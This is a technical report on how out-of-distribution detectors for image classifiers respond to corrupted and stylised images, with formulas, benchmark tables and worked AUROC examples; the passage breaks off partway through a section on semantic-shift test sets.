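# How out-of-distribution detectors respond to corrupted and stylised images, and what this shows about their reliance on low-level image statistics

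## What does an out-of-distribution detector measure, and what counts as a corrupted or stylised image?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when a model's input differs in kind from the data the model learned from. An image classifier can only answer with one of its training classes, so a classifier of dog breeds given a photograph of a teapot still returns a dog breed, sometimes with high confidence. An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier, scores every image, and flags those that score below a threshold, so that the system can defer to a person or fall back on a cautious default. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, name medical diagnosis and self-driving cars as applications where OOD detection matters.

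An image can be unfamiliar because it shows an object absent from the training data, or because it shows a familiar object that is blurred, noisy, fogged, drawn or painted. Detector scores tend to fall in both cases, but Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) concluded in *ImageNet-OOD* that recent detectors are more sensitive to the change of appearance than to the new object. One suspected reason is that the scores depend partly on low-level image statistics, such as contrast, colour and fine detail, which a program can measure without recognising anything in the picture.

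### From a photograph to a flag

Take a photograph of a dog and a ResNet-50, a widely used image network with fifty layers, whose training data was ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The network passes the pixels through layer after layer of filters and ends with a list of 2,048 numbers, the penultimate features, written here as $h(x)$ for an image $x$. The last layer multiplies this list by a weight matrix and adds a constant for each class, $f(x) = W h(x) + b$, which yields 1,000 raw class scores known as logits. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

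$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest probability. A post-hoc detector computes a single number $S(x)$ from the features, logits or probabilities of this trained network, without retraining it. Here a higher number always means "more like the training data". The detector accepts the image if $S(x)$ is at least the threshold $\tau$ and flags it otherwise.

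Researchers normally set the threshold $\tau$ using only in-distribution images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual practice of choosing it so that a high share of these images, such as 95%, passes. At 95%, the detector flags about one in twenty in-distribution images. Because the images used to set the threshold are normally clean, the procedure doesn't control how many blurred or painted images of dogs the detector flags.

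### Scores computed from the logits

The oldest of the common scores is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), $S(x) = \max_i p_i(x)$. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it because correctly classified images tend to get a higher top probability than misclassified or OOD ones. They did not claim that the probability is trustworthy on its own. A classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. But detection depends on the ranking, and real digits scored above noise in about 90% of pairs.

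Max-logit skips the softmax and uses the largest logit as the score, $S(x) = \max_i f_i(x)$. It does this because a classifier with hundreds of classes often has several near-identical ones. The softmax splits the probability among them, so a familiar dog of uncertain breed can get a low MSP. Hendrycks and colleagues found that the gain over MSP depends heavily on the number and similarity of the classes. With Places365, a large collection of scene photographs, as the training data, the average share of correctly ordered pairs rose from 76.0% with MSP to 85.8% with max-logit. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten distinct classes, it rose only from 90.08% to 90.22%.

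The energy score uses every logit at once:

$$S(x) = T \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

The temperature $T$ is usually 1. In *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) call the negative of this score the energy. They argue that training lowers the energy of training images, so unfamiliar images should have higher energy and thus a lower score.

An example with three classes shows how these scores differ. For the logits (6, 2, 1), the exponentials are about 403.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 413.5. MSP is 403.4 / 413.5 = 0.976, and the energy score is the natural logarithm of 413.5, or 6.02. The other two rows below each change the logits differently.

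| Logits | Max-logit | MSP | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 2, 1) | 6 | 0.976 | 6.02 |
| (3, −1, −2) | 3 | 0.976 | 3.02 |
| (3, 2, 1) | 3 | 0.665 | 3.41 |

Lowering all three logits by 3 leaves MSP unchanged and reduces the max-logit and energy scores by 3. Lowering only the top logit changes all three scores. Liu and colleagues derive the relation behind this, which in this report's notation is log MSP = max-logit − energy score, and they regard the cancellation as a defect of MSP. They illustrate it with two real images, one from CIFAR-10 and one of a house number from SVHN, a street-view collection. The images had MSP values of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

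A weakness in the argument for energy is that training does not directly control the overall level of the logits. The standard training loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, and therefore on differences between logits, so it is identical for the first two rows of the table. The loss falls as the gap between the right class and the others grows, whatever the overall level of the logits for an image. That level, which energy and max-logit include and MSP discards, is a by-product of training, though it may still be informative. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that OOD images give flatter logits than familiar images, with a lower maximum and higher values for the remaining classes, although the average logit is often similar. A lower maximum reduces all three scores. Higher remaining logits reduce MSP further but slightly raise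 the energy score, because every logit adds to its sum.

### Scores that measure distance to stored training features

Another family of detectors compares the penultimate features of a new image with a record of the training features. The Mahalanobis score of Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, keeps the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by all classes:

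$$S(x) = \max_c \; -\left(h(x)-\mu_c\right)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} \left(h(x)-\mu_c\right)$$

The Mahalanobis score is the negative squared distance from an image's features to the nearest class average, scaled by the normal spread of the features. A deviation in a direction where training images hardly vary lowers the score more than an equal deviation in a direction where they vary a lot. Distance is useful because a softmax classifier can assign very high confidence to a point far from all training data if the point lies well to one side of the decision boundary.

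The formula treats the features of each class as a Gaussian cloud. Lee and colleagues support this by showing that Gaussian classes with a common covariance lead to class probabilities of the same form as a softmax, which makes the assumption natural but does not establish it. When Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test of normality on the features of each class, it failed. Their alternative, k-nearest-neighbour distance (KNN), needs no assumption about shape. It rescales every feature vector to length one, $z = h(x)/\lVert h(x)\rVert$, stores the rescaled vectors of the training images, and scores a new image by its distance to the $k$-th closest of them:

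$$S(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

Sun and colleagues used $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10 and $k = 200$ for CIFAR-100. An image with many close neighbours among the training images scores near zero, and an isolated one scores well below zero. Because of the rescaling, the KNN score depends on the direction of the feature vector but not on its length.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, mixes distance with logits. It first finds the directions in feature space along which the training features vary most, then measures the part of the new image's (centred) features that lies outside them, the residual $h^{\perp}(x)$:

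$$S(x) = \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)} - \alpha \lVert h^{\perp}(x) \rVert$$

The constant $\alpha$ scales the residual to the typical size of the largest logit on training images. The original version treats the scaled residual as an extra "virtual" class and takes its softmax probability, which ranks images in the same order. ViM uses the residual because an image can have an abnormal feature component that barely affects any logit and that only a comparison with training features will reveal.

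All these scores can also use features from earlier layers, where a network's filters respond more to edges, colours and textures than to whole objects. Lee and colleagues found that Mahalanobis scores from early layers often separated the test sets better than scores from the last layer, and they got their best results by combining layers. But in *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of about forty methods under common conditions, the multi-layer version ordered 49.7% of pairs correctly on the harder new-class test sets for ImageNet-1K, which is chance level. The version using only the last layer reached 55.4%.

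### Scores that edit activations first

ReAct and ASH change the internal activations and then compute an ordinary logit score, usually energy. ReAct (rectified activations) clips each penultimate-layer feature at a ceiling $c$, a high percentile of the activations on familiar images, so that $\bar{h}_j = \min(h_j, c)$. Unfamiliar images sometimes drive a few units far above their normal range, and clipping removes the excess that would otherwise inflate the logits.

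ASH (activation shaping) works from the other end. At a late layer it sets a large share of the activations, the smallest ones, to zero and simplifies what remains. In the variant ASH-B, each of the $n$ surviving activations takes the same value, the original total divided by $n$:

$$\tilde{h}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i h_i$$

ASH is based on the idea that a trained network's late activations contain far more detail than classification requires, and that pruning the excess widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. Whether this works depends on the network and the data. Zhang and colleagues found ASH to be the best post-hoc method for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K. On CIFAR-10, it ordered only 75% to 78% of pairs correctly, compared with 88% to 91% for plain MSP. Both ASH and ReAct also lost much of their advantage on vision transformers, a newer type of network.

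Yang and colleagues group the methods differently, counting ViM, ReAct and ASH-B as "feature-based" along with Mahalanobis and KNN, because all five operate on the penultimate layer.

### Semantic shift and covariate shift

Write $P_{tr}$ for the distribution of training images $x$ and labels $y$, and $P_{te}$ for the distribution the classifier meets in use. Yang and colleagues define covariate shift as a change in the images that leaves the relation between image and label intact:

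$$P_{tr}(x) \neq P_{te}(x), \qquad P_{tr}(y \mid x) = P_{te}(y \mid x)$$

A foggy photograph of a dog is rare in the training data, but "dog" is still the right answer. Such a picture is a shifted known-class image; papers often write "covariate-shifted ID" or csID. Semantic shift is the arrival of classes that training did not include. If $Y_{tr}$ and $Y_{te}$ are the sets of training and test labels, then:

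$$Y_{tr} \cap Y_{te} = \emptyset$$

The line between the two is less firm than the formulas suggest, because it depends on how broadly the classes are defined. Yang and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained to separate dogs from vehicles, which may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles. A cat belongs to a new class if the known class is "dog", but is just an odd-looking member of the known class if that class is "animal".

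Test sets of new classes usually differ from the training images in appearance too. Sets that are hard to tell from the training classes are called near-OOD, and those that are easy to tell apart are called far-OOD. In the CIFAR-10 benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, the far-OOD sets contain digits, textures and scenes, which differ from the training images in both low-level statistics and meaning. Zhang and colleagues attribute the easier detection to both differences, so a high score on such a set does not show which one the detector picked up. To separate the two, Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD from 31,807 images of 637 new classes in ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K, so that the new images went through the same collection process as the familiar ones. The separation is imperfect, and Yang and colleagues describe it as minimising covariate shift.

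### Corrupted and stylised images

"Low-level image statistics" covers several measurable properties of an image. Contrast is the spread between dark and light pixels, and colour is the distribution of pixel values across the red, green and blue channels. Local pixel correlation is how well one pixel predicts its neighbour. Frequency content is how much of the image's variation is in fine detail (high frequencies) and how much is in broad, gradual changes (low frequencies). Compressibility is how small a file the image fits into without loss. Two images can match or differ on all of these statistics, whether they show the same dog or a dog and a teapot.

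A corrupted image is an existing photograph that an algorithm has degraded. A stylised image shows a known object in another form, such as a drawing, painting or toy. Four datasets supply most of the shifted known-class images in this literature, and all four take their labels from ImageNet-1K. The last two columns of the table are based on how each dataset's makers obtained the images, not on pixel measurements.

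| Dataset | Contents | What changes | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | ImageNet photographs under 15 corruption types, each at severities 1 to 5 | Depends on the corruption | Object, pose and layout |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 renditions of 200 classes, such as paintings, cartoons, embroidery and toys | Colour, texture, contrast and frequency content, in no fixed direction | The class; no statistic stays constant |
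| ImageNet-Sketch | About 50,000 black-and-white sketches of all 1,000 classes | Colour and most texture disappear; sharp lines on plain ground | Outline and main parts of the object |
| ImageNet-V2 | 10,000 new photographs, collected by a repeat of ImageNet's procedure | Little, by design | Ordinary photographic statistics |

Different corruptions in ImageNet-C change the same image statistics in opposite directions. Noise adds high-frequency variation, weakens the correlation between neighbouring pixels and makes the file harder to compress, but leaves broad areas of colour roughly unchanged. Blur removes fine detail, strengthens the correlation and makes the file easier to compress. Fog lowers contrast and washes out colour. A change of brightness shifts all pixels together and hardly alters the differences between neighbours, except where pixels reach pure white. JPEG compression discards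 fine detail and introduces faint edges between small square blocks. A detector that depended on only one statistic should therefore react to some corruptions and not to others, or give higher scores for some.

ImageNet-C is also useful for this kind of study because every corrupted picture has a clean original, so a researcher can score the same image before and after corruption. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch have no such pairs. A plush dog differs from a photographed dog in its proportions and material, and usually in its surroundings too, so a low score alone doesn't show that the detector is responding to low-level statistics. ImageNet-V2 is the closest to a baseline, since it shows how scores change on new photographs in the same style. Zhang and colleagues call its shift "resampling bias".

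### AUROC, FPR95 and the choice of the positive class

The standard measure of a detector's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random in-distribution image scores higher than a random OOD image, so 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. The "correctly ordered pairs" above are AUROC values. FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, so lower is better.

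Suppose a detector gives twenty clean images of known classes the whole-number scores from 11 to 30, and gives five images of new classes the scores 4, 8, 11.5, 14.5 and 20.5. Pairing each known-class image with each new-class image makes 100 pairs. The known-class image has the higher score in 20 + 20 + 19 + 16 + 10 = 85 of them, so the AUROC is 85%. A threshold of 12 accepts nineteen of the twenty known-class images, or 95%. It also accepts two of the five new-class images, those at 14.5 and 20.5, so the FPR95 is 40%.

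If we add five blurred images of known classes, with scores of 5, 6, 7, 9 and 10, the threshold of 12 flags all of them. A full-spectrum evaluation, which counts both clean and shifted images of known classes as in-distribution, gives an AUROC of 92 out of 125 pairs, or 73.6%. To accept 95% of the enlarged group, the threshold must drop to 6, which doubles FPR95 to 80%. Comparing only the blurred images with the new classes gives an AUROC of 7 out of 25 pairs, or 28%. A value below 50% in such a comparison means that the detector tends to rate new objects as more familiar than altered images of known ones.

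AUROC and FPR95 can rank detectors differently. In Liu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, with texture photographs as the OOD set, the energy score had a better FPR95 than MSP (52.8% against 59.3%) but a worse AUROC (85.2% against 88.5%).

Papers also disagree about which group to call positive. Yang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues count in-distribution images as positive, while Zhang and colleagues count OOD images as positive and use a higher score to mean "more out-of-distribution". AUROC is the same either way if the sign of the score flips along with the labels, as Hendrycks and Gimpel point out, but FPR95 is not. With OOD images as the positive class, FPR95 is the share of known-class images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of the OOD images. In the example with twenty clean images, the threshold must catch all five new-class images, which also flags ten known ones, so FPR95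 is 50% instead of 40%. Lee and colleagues report the share of OOD images detected, which is the complement of FPR95 with in-distribution images as positive, so higher is better.

Which images a detector should flag depends on the goal of detection, not on any of these measures. New-class detection aims to flag only images of classes absent from training, so a blurred image of a dog should pass if dogs were a training class. Failure detection aims to flag every image the classifier gets wrong, whatever the reason, so the same image should pass only if the classifier still labels it correctly.

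## How far do detector scores move on corrupted and stylised images?

AUROC measures how well a detector's scores separate two groups of images, so a change in AUROC does not show which group's scores have moved. The same AUROC also means different things in different experiments, depending on which groups contain altered images. Some experiments compare altered images of known classes with clean photographs of new classes. Others mix altered images with clean ones, or corrupt images of both known and new classes.

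| Test | Counted as in-distribution | Counted as OOD | Meaning of an AUROC below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted against clean | Altered images of training classes | Clean images of new classes | Altered appearance lowers the score more than a new object does |
| Pooled | Clean and altered images of training classes | Clean images of new classes | The same, and strongly enough to outweigh the clean images |
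| Both corrupted | Corrupted images of training classes | Images of new classes with the same corruption | Corruption has reversed the order of known and new classes |

### Altered images of known classes against clean images of new ones

Yang and colleagues ran the shifted-against-clean test with nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The new-class images came from ImageNet-OOD, a dataset they built. The table gives AUROC in per cent, averaged over the networks. Max-cosine is similar to max-logit but uses only the angle between the features and each class's weights.

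| Detector | Clean ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8 | 55.5 | 48.0 | 46.4 |
| Max-logit | 80.5 | 52.3 | 40.4 | 41.0 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 51.5 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Max-cosine | 80.7 | 55.4 | 36.3 | 38.0 |
| ASH-B | 79.5 | 51.5 | 46.2 | 41.8 |
| ReAct | 63.4 | 41.4 | 35.0 | 36.9 |
| ViM | 79.8 | 46.4 | 35.9 | 31.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 64.8 | 43.6 | 37.8 | 30.7 |
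| KNN | 59.3 | 39.7 | 36.9 | 26.3 |

When all the images are clean, MSP and ViM each order 79.8% of pairs correctly. When sketches replace the clean images of known classes, MSP drops to 46.4% and ViM to 31.8%. All nine detectors fall below 50% on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, and four fall below 50% on ImageNet-C.

ViM's AUROC of 31.8% means that it tends to score sketches of familiar objects as more out-of-distribution than photographs of unfamiliar ones, which is the wrong order for detecting new classes. If the task were to detect sketches instead, the same scores would give a fair AUROC of 68.2%.

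A rough calculation turns these AUROCs into distances. Suppose that, after some rescaling that preserves their order, the scores of each group follow a bell curve of the same width. AUROC then depends only on the gap $d$ between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. For MSP, 79.8% corresponds to a gap of 1.18, so new-class images score about 1.2 standard deviations below clean images of known classes. The 48.0% for ImageNet-R corresponds to a gap of −0.07, so those images score slightly lower than the new-class images, about 1.25 standard deviations below the clean ones. The same calculation for five of the detectors gives the following distances below clean ImageNet-1K.

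| Detector | New classes | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Energy | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| ViM | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| KNN | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The equal-width assumption is probably not exactly right, since a mixture of paintings, toys and embroidery is likely to vary more than ordinary photographs, and the inputs are averages over 13 networks. Still, the conversion shows that altered images lower KNN's score less than MSP's, even though KNN has the lowest AUROC on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-Sketch. KNN's AUROCs are so low because new classes hardly lower its score.

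Yang and colleagues infer from MSP's higher AUROCs that newer detectors are more susceptible to covariate shift. For energy and ViM, this is true in absolute terms, because altered images move their scores further than they move MSP's. For KNN and Mahalanobis, it is true only relative to how far new classes move their scores. On ImageNet-R, KNN's score falls more than twice as far as it does for a new class, while MSP's falls almost equally far for both.

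Detectors' response to new classes also depends on where the photographs come from. Yang and colleagues repeated the clean comparison with OpenImage-O, a hand-selected set from a different photo collection. ASH-B led MSP by 5.5 points there (90.1% against 84.6%) but trailed it by 0.3 points on ImageNet-OOD. ViM's lead of 4.3 points also disappeared on ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues suspect that images from another source differ slightly in appearance and that the newer detectors exploit these differences. But the two sets also differ in content. ImageNet-OOD leaves out every class that WordNet, the dictionary behind ImageNet's labels, lists under "organism", so some of the lost advantage may come from the choice of objects.

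### Clean and altered images of known classes in one pool

The pooled test is the full-spectrum evaluation introduced earlier. It represents practical use, where a detector receives both clean and altered images. Zhang and colleagues credit the idea to Jingkang Yang, Kaiyang Zhou and Ziwei Liu, who proposed it in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). Zhang and colleagues' version for ImageNet-1K uses 45,000 clean and 50,000 shifted images as in-distribution data. The shifted images are all 30,000 from ImageNet-R, all 10,000 from ImageNet-V2 and a sample of 10,000 from ImageNet-C, spread evenly over its 75 combinations of corruption type and severity.

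With a ResNet-50, adding the shifted images reduced MSP's AUROC from 76.02% to 60.79% on the near-OOD sets and from 85.23% to 72.32% on the far-OOD sets. Most other detectors lost more than ten points on the near-OOD sets. MSP's pooled near-OOD AUROC of about 61% overstates how well it works on altered images, because the clean images account for nearly all of the remaining detection performance.

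A random in-distribution image from the pool is clean with probability $n_c/(n_c+n_s)$ and shifted otherwise, where $n_c$ and $n_s$ are the numbers of clean and shifted images. The pooled AUROC is therefore a weighted average of two separate ones:

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{n_c}{n_c+n_s}\,A_c + \frac{n_s}{n_c+n_s}\,A_s$$

For MSP on near-OOD, this gives 60.79 = 0.474 × 76.02 + 0.526 × $A_s$, so $A_s$ is about 47.1%, which means MSP does slightly worse than chance on the shifted images alone. The table repeats the calculation for two more detectors, GradNorm and SHE. GradNorm scores an image by the size of the gradient of the difference between the network's prediction and one that gives every class equal probability. SHE compares the image's features with patterns stored from the training data.

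| Detector and test set | Clean only | Pooled | Shifted only (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, near-OOD | 76.0 | 60.8 | 47.1 |
| GradNorm, near-OOD | 73.0 | 62.7 | 53.5 |
| SHE, near-OOD | 73.8 | 61.2 | 49.9 |
| MSP, far-OOD | 85.2 | 72.3 | 60.7 |
| GradNorm, far-OOD | 90.3 | 83.5 | 77.4 |
| SHE, far-OOD | 90.9 | 83.0 | 75.9 |

All three detectors score shifted images of known classes about as low as near-OOD images, but still tend to score them higher than far-OOD images such as textures.

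MSP's 47.1% is close to the 48.0% and 46.4% that Yang and colleagues found for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, but the agreement is partly luck. A fifth of the shifted images in the pool are ordinary photographs from ImageNet-V2. If these scored the same as the clean images, the corrupted and stylised ones would have to average about 40% to produce the overall 47.1%. Combining Yang and colleagues' MSP figures for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-C in the same three-to-one ratio gives 50%, so the pooled benchmark appears to be harder than theirs. It uses different new-class sets and a single network, and even its clean AUROC is almost four points lower.

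The size of the pooled drop also depends on the share $s$ of in-distribution images that are shifted. MSP's near-OOD AUROC is about 76.0 − 28.9$s$, so it would be 73.1% with one shifted image in ten and 50.0% with nine in ten. The published 60.8% corresponds to a shifted share of 53%, which follows from the sizes of the available datasets. Predicting how a detector would perform in a particular setting requires separate clean and shifted AUROCs and an estimate of how often altered images occur there. FPR95 can't be split into clean and shifted parts in this way, because adding shifted images also moves the threshold.

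### Known and new classes under the same corruption

Fog or a dirty lens affects familiar and unfamiliar objects alike, so Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, corrupted both the known-class and new-class images. (This is not the Lee behind the Mahalanobis score.) Their classifier was RegNetY-16GF, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The new classes came from five sets: ImageNet-O (objects outside the 1,000 training classes), Places and SUN (scenes), iNaturalist (plants and animals), and Textures. They applied the 15 standard corruptions at severity 5, the strongest, and computed AUROC in batches of 100 known-class and 100 new-class images.

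The paper mainly proposes an adaptive detector called DART, but the existing detectors it compares DART with are more informative here. One of them, ODIN, changes an image's pixels slightly to widen the gap in confidence between familiar and unfamiliar images, then computes a softmax score with a raised temperature.

| Detector | Clean | Both corrupted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 57.26 | 77.44 | +20.18 |
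| ODIN | 81.86 | 80.01 | −1.85 |
| ReAct | 70.67 | 64.04 | −6.63 |
| Energy | 85.52 | 76.15 | −9.37 |
| Max-logit | 86.43 | 75.67 | −10.76 |
| MSP | 86.94 | 72.81 | −14.13 |
| KNN | 75.87 | 37.77 | −38.10 |
| Mahalanobis, several layers | 86.86 | 36.38 | −50.48 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 80.57 | 26.25 | −54.32 |
| ViM | 87.60 | 30.28 | −57.32 |

With the same network and the same corrupted images, ODIN's AUROC stays at 80%, GradNorm's rises to 77% and ViM's falls well below 50%, to 30%. Corruption therefore can't be lowering every image's score by the same amount, because that would leave every AUROC unchanged. It also can't be erasing the information that distinguishes known classes from new ones, because that would move every detector towards 50%. The information is still in the network, and the detectors differ in whether their scores use it correctly. Lee and colleagues confirmed this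 by using the true labels to draw a line in feature space from the average new-class image to the average known-class image. Position along that line separated the two groups well even under severe corruption.

ViM's failure also varies across the five new-class sets. On corrupted ImageNet-O it scored 54.0%, close to chance, but on corrupted iNaturalist it scored 18.9%, so a plant or animal from outside the training classes outscored a known object in about four pairs out of five. MSP had its highest score of the five sets on iNaturalist, at 82.3%.

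The detectors that collapsed all compare an image with stored statistics of the training set. Lee and colleagues suggest that these statistics do not match the features of corrupted images. The eight detectors in their comparison that store nothing from training still averaged between 72.8% and 80.0%. Only one of the eleven that do store something reached that range. It averaged 73.7%, and it updates part of what it stores during testing.

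The mismatch between clean training features and corrupted images explains why these detectors fail, but not why so many of them rank known classes as more unusual than new ones. Corruption moves both known and new classes away from the clean training features, and the ranking reverses only if the known classes end up farther away. The length of the feature vector seems to play some part. A variant of the Mahalanobis score that first rescales all feature vectors to the same length kept an AUROC of 62.0%, compared with 26.3% for the ordinary version. Length can't be the whole explanation, because KNN also rescales its features and still fell to 37.8%.

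The results also depend heavily on the network. Lee and colleagues ran the same test with CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, on a network whose training included randomly distorted images. ViM fell from 75.6% to 62.9% and the single-layer Mahalanobis score from 70.0% to 59.2%, about as much as MSP, which fell from 75.3% to 61.6%. None of the existing detectors ended below chance (50%). On Swin-T, a vision transformer adapted to CIFAR-100, ViM fell below chance, from 66.3% to 45.8%, while ODIN stayed at 63.6%.

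GradNorm's improvement is no more general. On a second transformer, ViT-Tiny, corruption reduced its score from 75.2% to 58.4%. Its clean score of 57.3% on RegNetY-16GF is also unusually low compared with the 90.3% that Zhang and colleagues measured for GradNorm on far-OOD images with a ResNet-50. The two benchmarks share only some of their new-class sets, but a detector that starts near chance has a lot of room to improve. The RegNetY figures are good evidence that corruption can reverse a detector's ranking, but they help little in choosing a detector for another network.

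Corrupting both the known and the new classes, rather than only the known ones, raises some detectors' scores but not others'. MSP scored 55.5% when Yang and colleagues compared corrupted known classes with clean new ones, and 72.8% when both had the same corruption. Part of its poor result in the first test therefore probably comes from corrupting only the known classes. ViM scored 46.4% in the first test and only 30.3% when both were corrupted. The networks and new-class sets differ between the two papers, so the direction of these changes is more informative than their size.

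### Differences between types and strengths of corruption

An average over 15 corruptions can hide large differences between them, since noise and blur change many image statistics in opposite directions. Even networks with random weights respond to the two in opposite ways, as the next section describes. A further test by Lee and colleagues gives some idea of the differences. It uses a ResNet-50, and each batch mixes images from two or more conditions. The table shows AUROC in per cent.

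| Detector | Clean and Gaussian noise | Gaussian noise and snow | Snow and JPEG | All 15 corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.4 | 62.5 | 68.2 | 62.7 |
| Energy | 76.8 | 69.8 | 66.8 | 63.0 |
| GradNorm | 83.5 | 81.9 | 79.5 | 77.5 |
| ODIN | 77.7 | 83.5 | 97.4 | 92.2 |

Energy beats MSP by more than nine points when the batch contains clean and noisy images, but loses by more than one point when it contains images with snow and JPEG compression. ODIN scores almost twenty points higher on the second batch than on the first. A ranking of detectors on noisy images may therefore not hold for images with snow.

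MSP does no better when half of the images are clean than when all of them have snow or JPEG artefacts, probably because mixing conditions creates uneven pairs. If the known and new classes both split evenly between clean and noisy, a quarter of all pairs contain a noisy known object and a clean new one, as in the shifted-against-clean test. Another quarter contain a clean known object and a noisy new one. These pairs are easy, but they can't fully make up for the hard ones if the detector already orders clean pairs well.

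Which layers a detector uses also matters, and the best choice changes with the corruption. Lee and colleagues computed DART's score from one block of layers at a time, with corrupted CIFAR-100 as the known classes and corrupted Textures as the new ones. Noise harmed detection more in the later layers, while motion blur and brightness changes harmed it more in the earlier ones. The best single block had a standard deviation of 26 AUROC points across the 15 corruption types, and averaging the scores of several layers reduced this only to 17. DART is an adaptive detector that sometimes confuses its two groups, so these figures probably overstate how much an ordinary fixed score would vary.

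Differences in corruption severity can affect detector performance even more than differences in corruption type. DART separated ImageNet from iNaturalist almost perfectly when both had corruption of severity 1 or 3, and its AUROC was 90.4% when both had severity 5. With known classes at severity 5 and new classes at severity 1, the AUROC fell to 0.29%. An AUROC this close to zero means that DART still separated the two groups almost perfectly but mistook each for the other. Lee and colleagues suspect that heavily corrupted known objects get a lower MSP than lightly corrupted new ones, which would mislead DART because it uses MSP to decide which group is familiar. They think such a mismatch is unlikely when all images come from one place at one time.

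All these tests count a corrupted image of a known class as in-distribution. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) instead counts some damaged images as out-of-distribution, because a machine that sorts food should detect when its camera fails. The dataset contains 3.1 million photographs of small objects, mostly food, falling past a camera. Its classifiers cover four tasks, such as telling 12 varieties of wheat apart. The near-OOD images show foods outside the task. The "synthetic" group contains 25 kinds of artificially generated images that imitate camera faults, data corruption and transmission errors, including pictures with swapped colour channels. The AUROCs below are averages over the four tasks, two network types and three training runs. GRAM, the best detector in this benchmark, records which activations tend to occur together within each layer.

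| Detector | Near-OOD (other foods) | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 88.1 | 99.9 |
| ViM | 85.5 | 96.4 |
| KNN | 84.3 | 94.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 82.3 | 89.7 |
| MSP | 79.9 | 77.7 |
| Energy | 77.6 | 69.3 |
| Max-logit | 78.3 | 69.1 |

The detectors that compare features with a record of the training data detect the synthetic images more easily than unfamiliar foods. The three that use only the logits or probabilities detect them less easily, so unusual low-level statistics do not lower every score by a large amount. ViM leads MSP by 5.6 points on unfamiliar foods and by 18.7 on synthetic images. ViM's strong response to appearance helps it detect a faulty camera but makes it worse at accepting sketches of known objects.

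Krumpl and colleagues warn that this ranking may not hold on other data. The photographs, taken under fixed lighting against a plain blue background, vary far less than ImageNet's, and they argue that this gives the network compact, regular features, which suit distance-based detectors. They also consider FPR95 too lenient for sorting, where throwing away 5% of good food is unacceptable, so they report the share of OOD images that pass when the threshold accepts 99% of known products. By that measure, 2.4% of the synthetic images get past GRAM, 23.9% get past ViM and 79.7% get past MSP.

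## Is appearance the cause, or are these images simply further from the training data?

A sketch of a dog can score lower than a photograph of an anvil, an object outside ImageNet-1K's classes, for either of two reasons. The detector may be reacting to the sketch's missing colour and texture. Or the sketch may differ more from the training photographs than the photograph of the anvil does in every respect, including shape and background, so any measure of distance from the training data would rank it lower.

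Ordinary test sets change class and appearance together, so they can't separate these explanations. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining detectors, notes the same problem in far-OOD sets. Yang and colleagues tried to separate the explanations with ImageNet-OOD and three further tests of what detectors' scores respond to.

### A test set in which mainly the class changes

Taking new classes from ImageNet-21K keeps the image source the same but lets in pictures of known objects. *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) proposed the Semantic Shift Benchmark to test for new meaning rather than low-level change, and *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) used its ImageNet-21K classes to isolate semantic shift. The NINCO team, who built a smaller hand-checked set of new classes, drew 400 images from each of the benchmark's easy and hard halves and removed those showing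 an ImageNet-1K object. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 151 of the easy images and 208 of the hard ones remained. A detector tested on such data loses points for correctly accepting a picture of a known object, so semantic shift looks harder to detect than it is.

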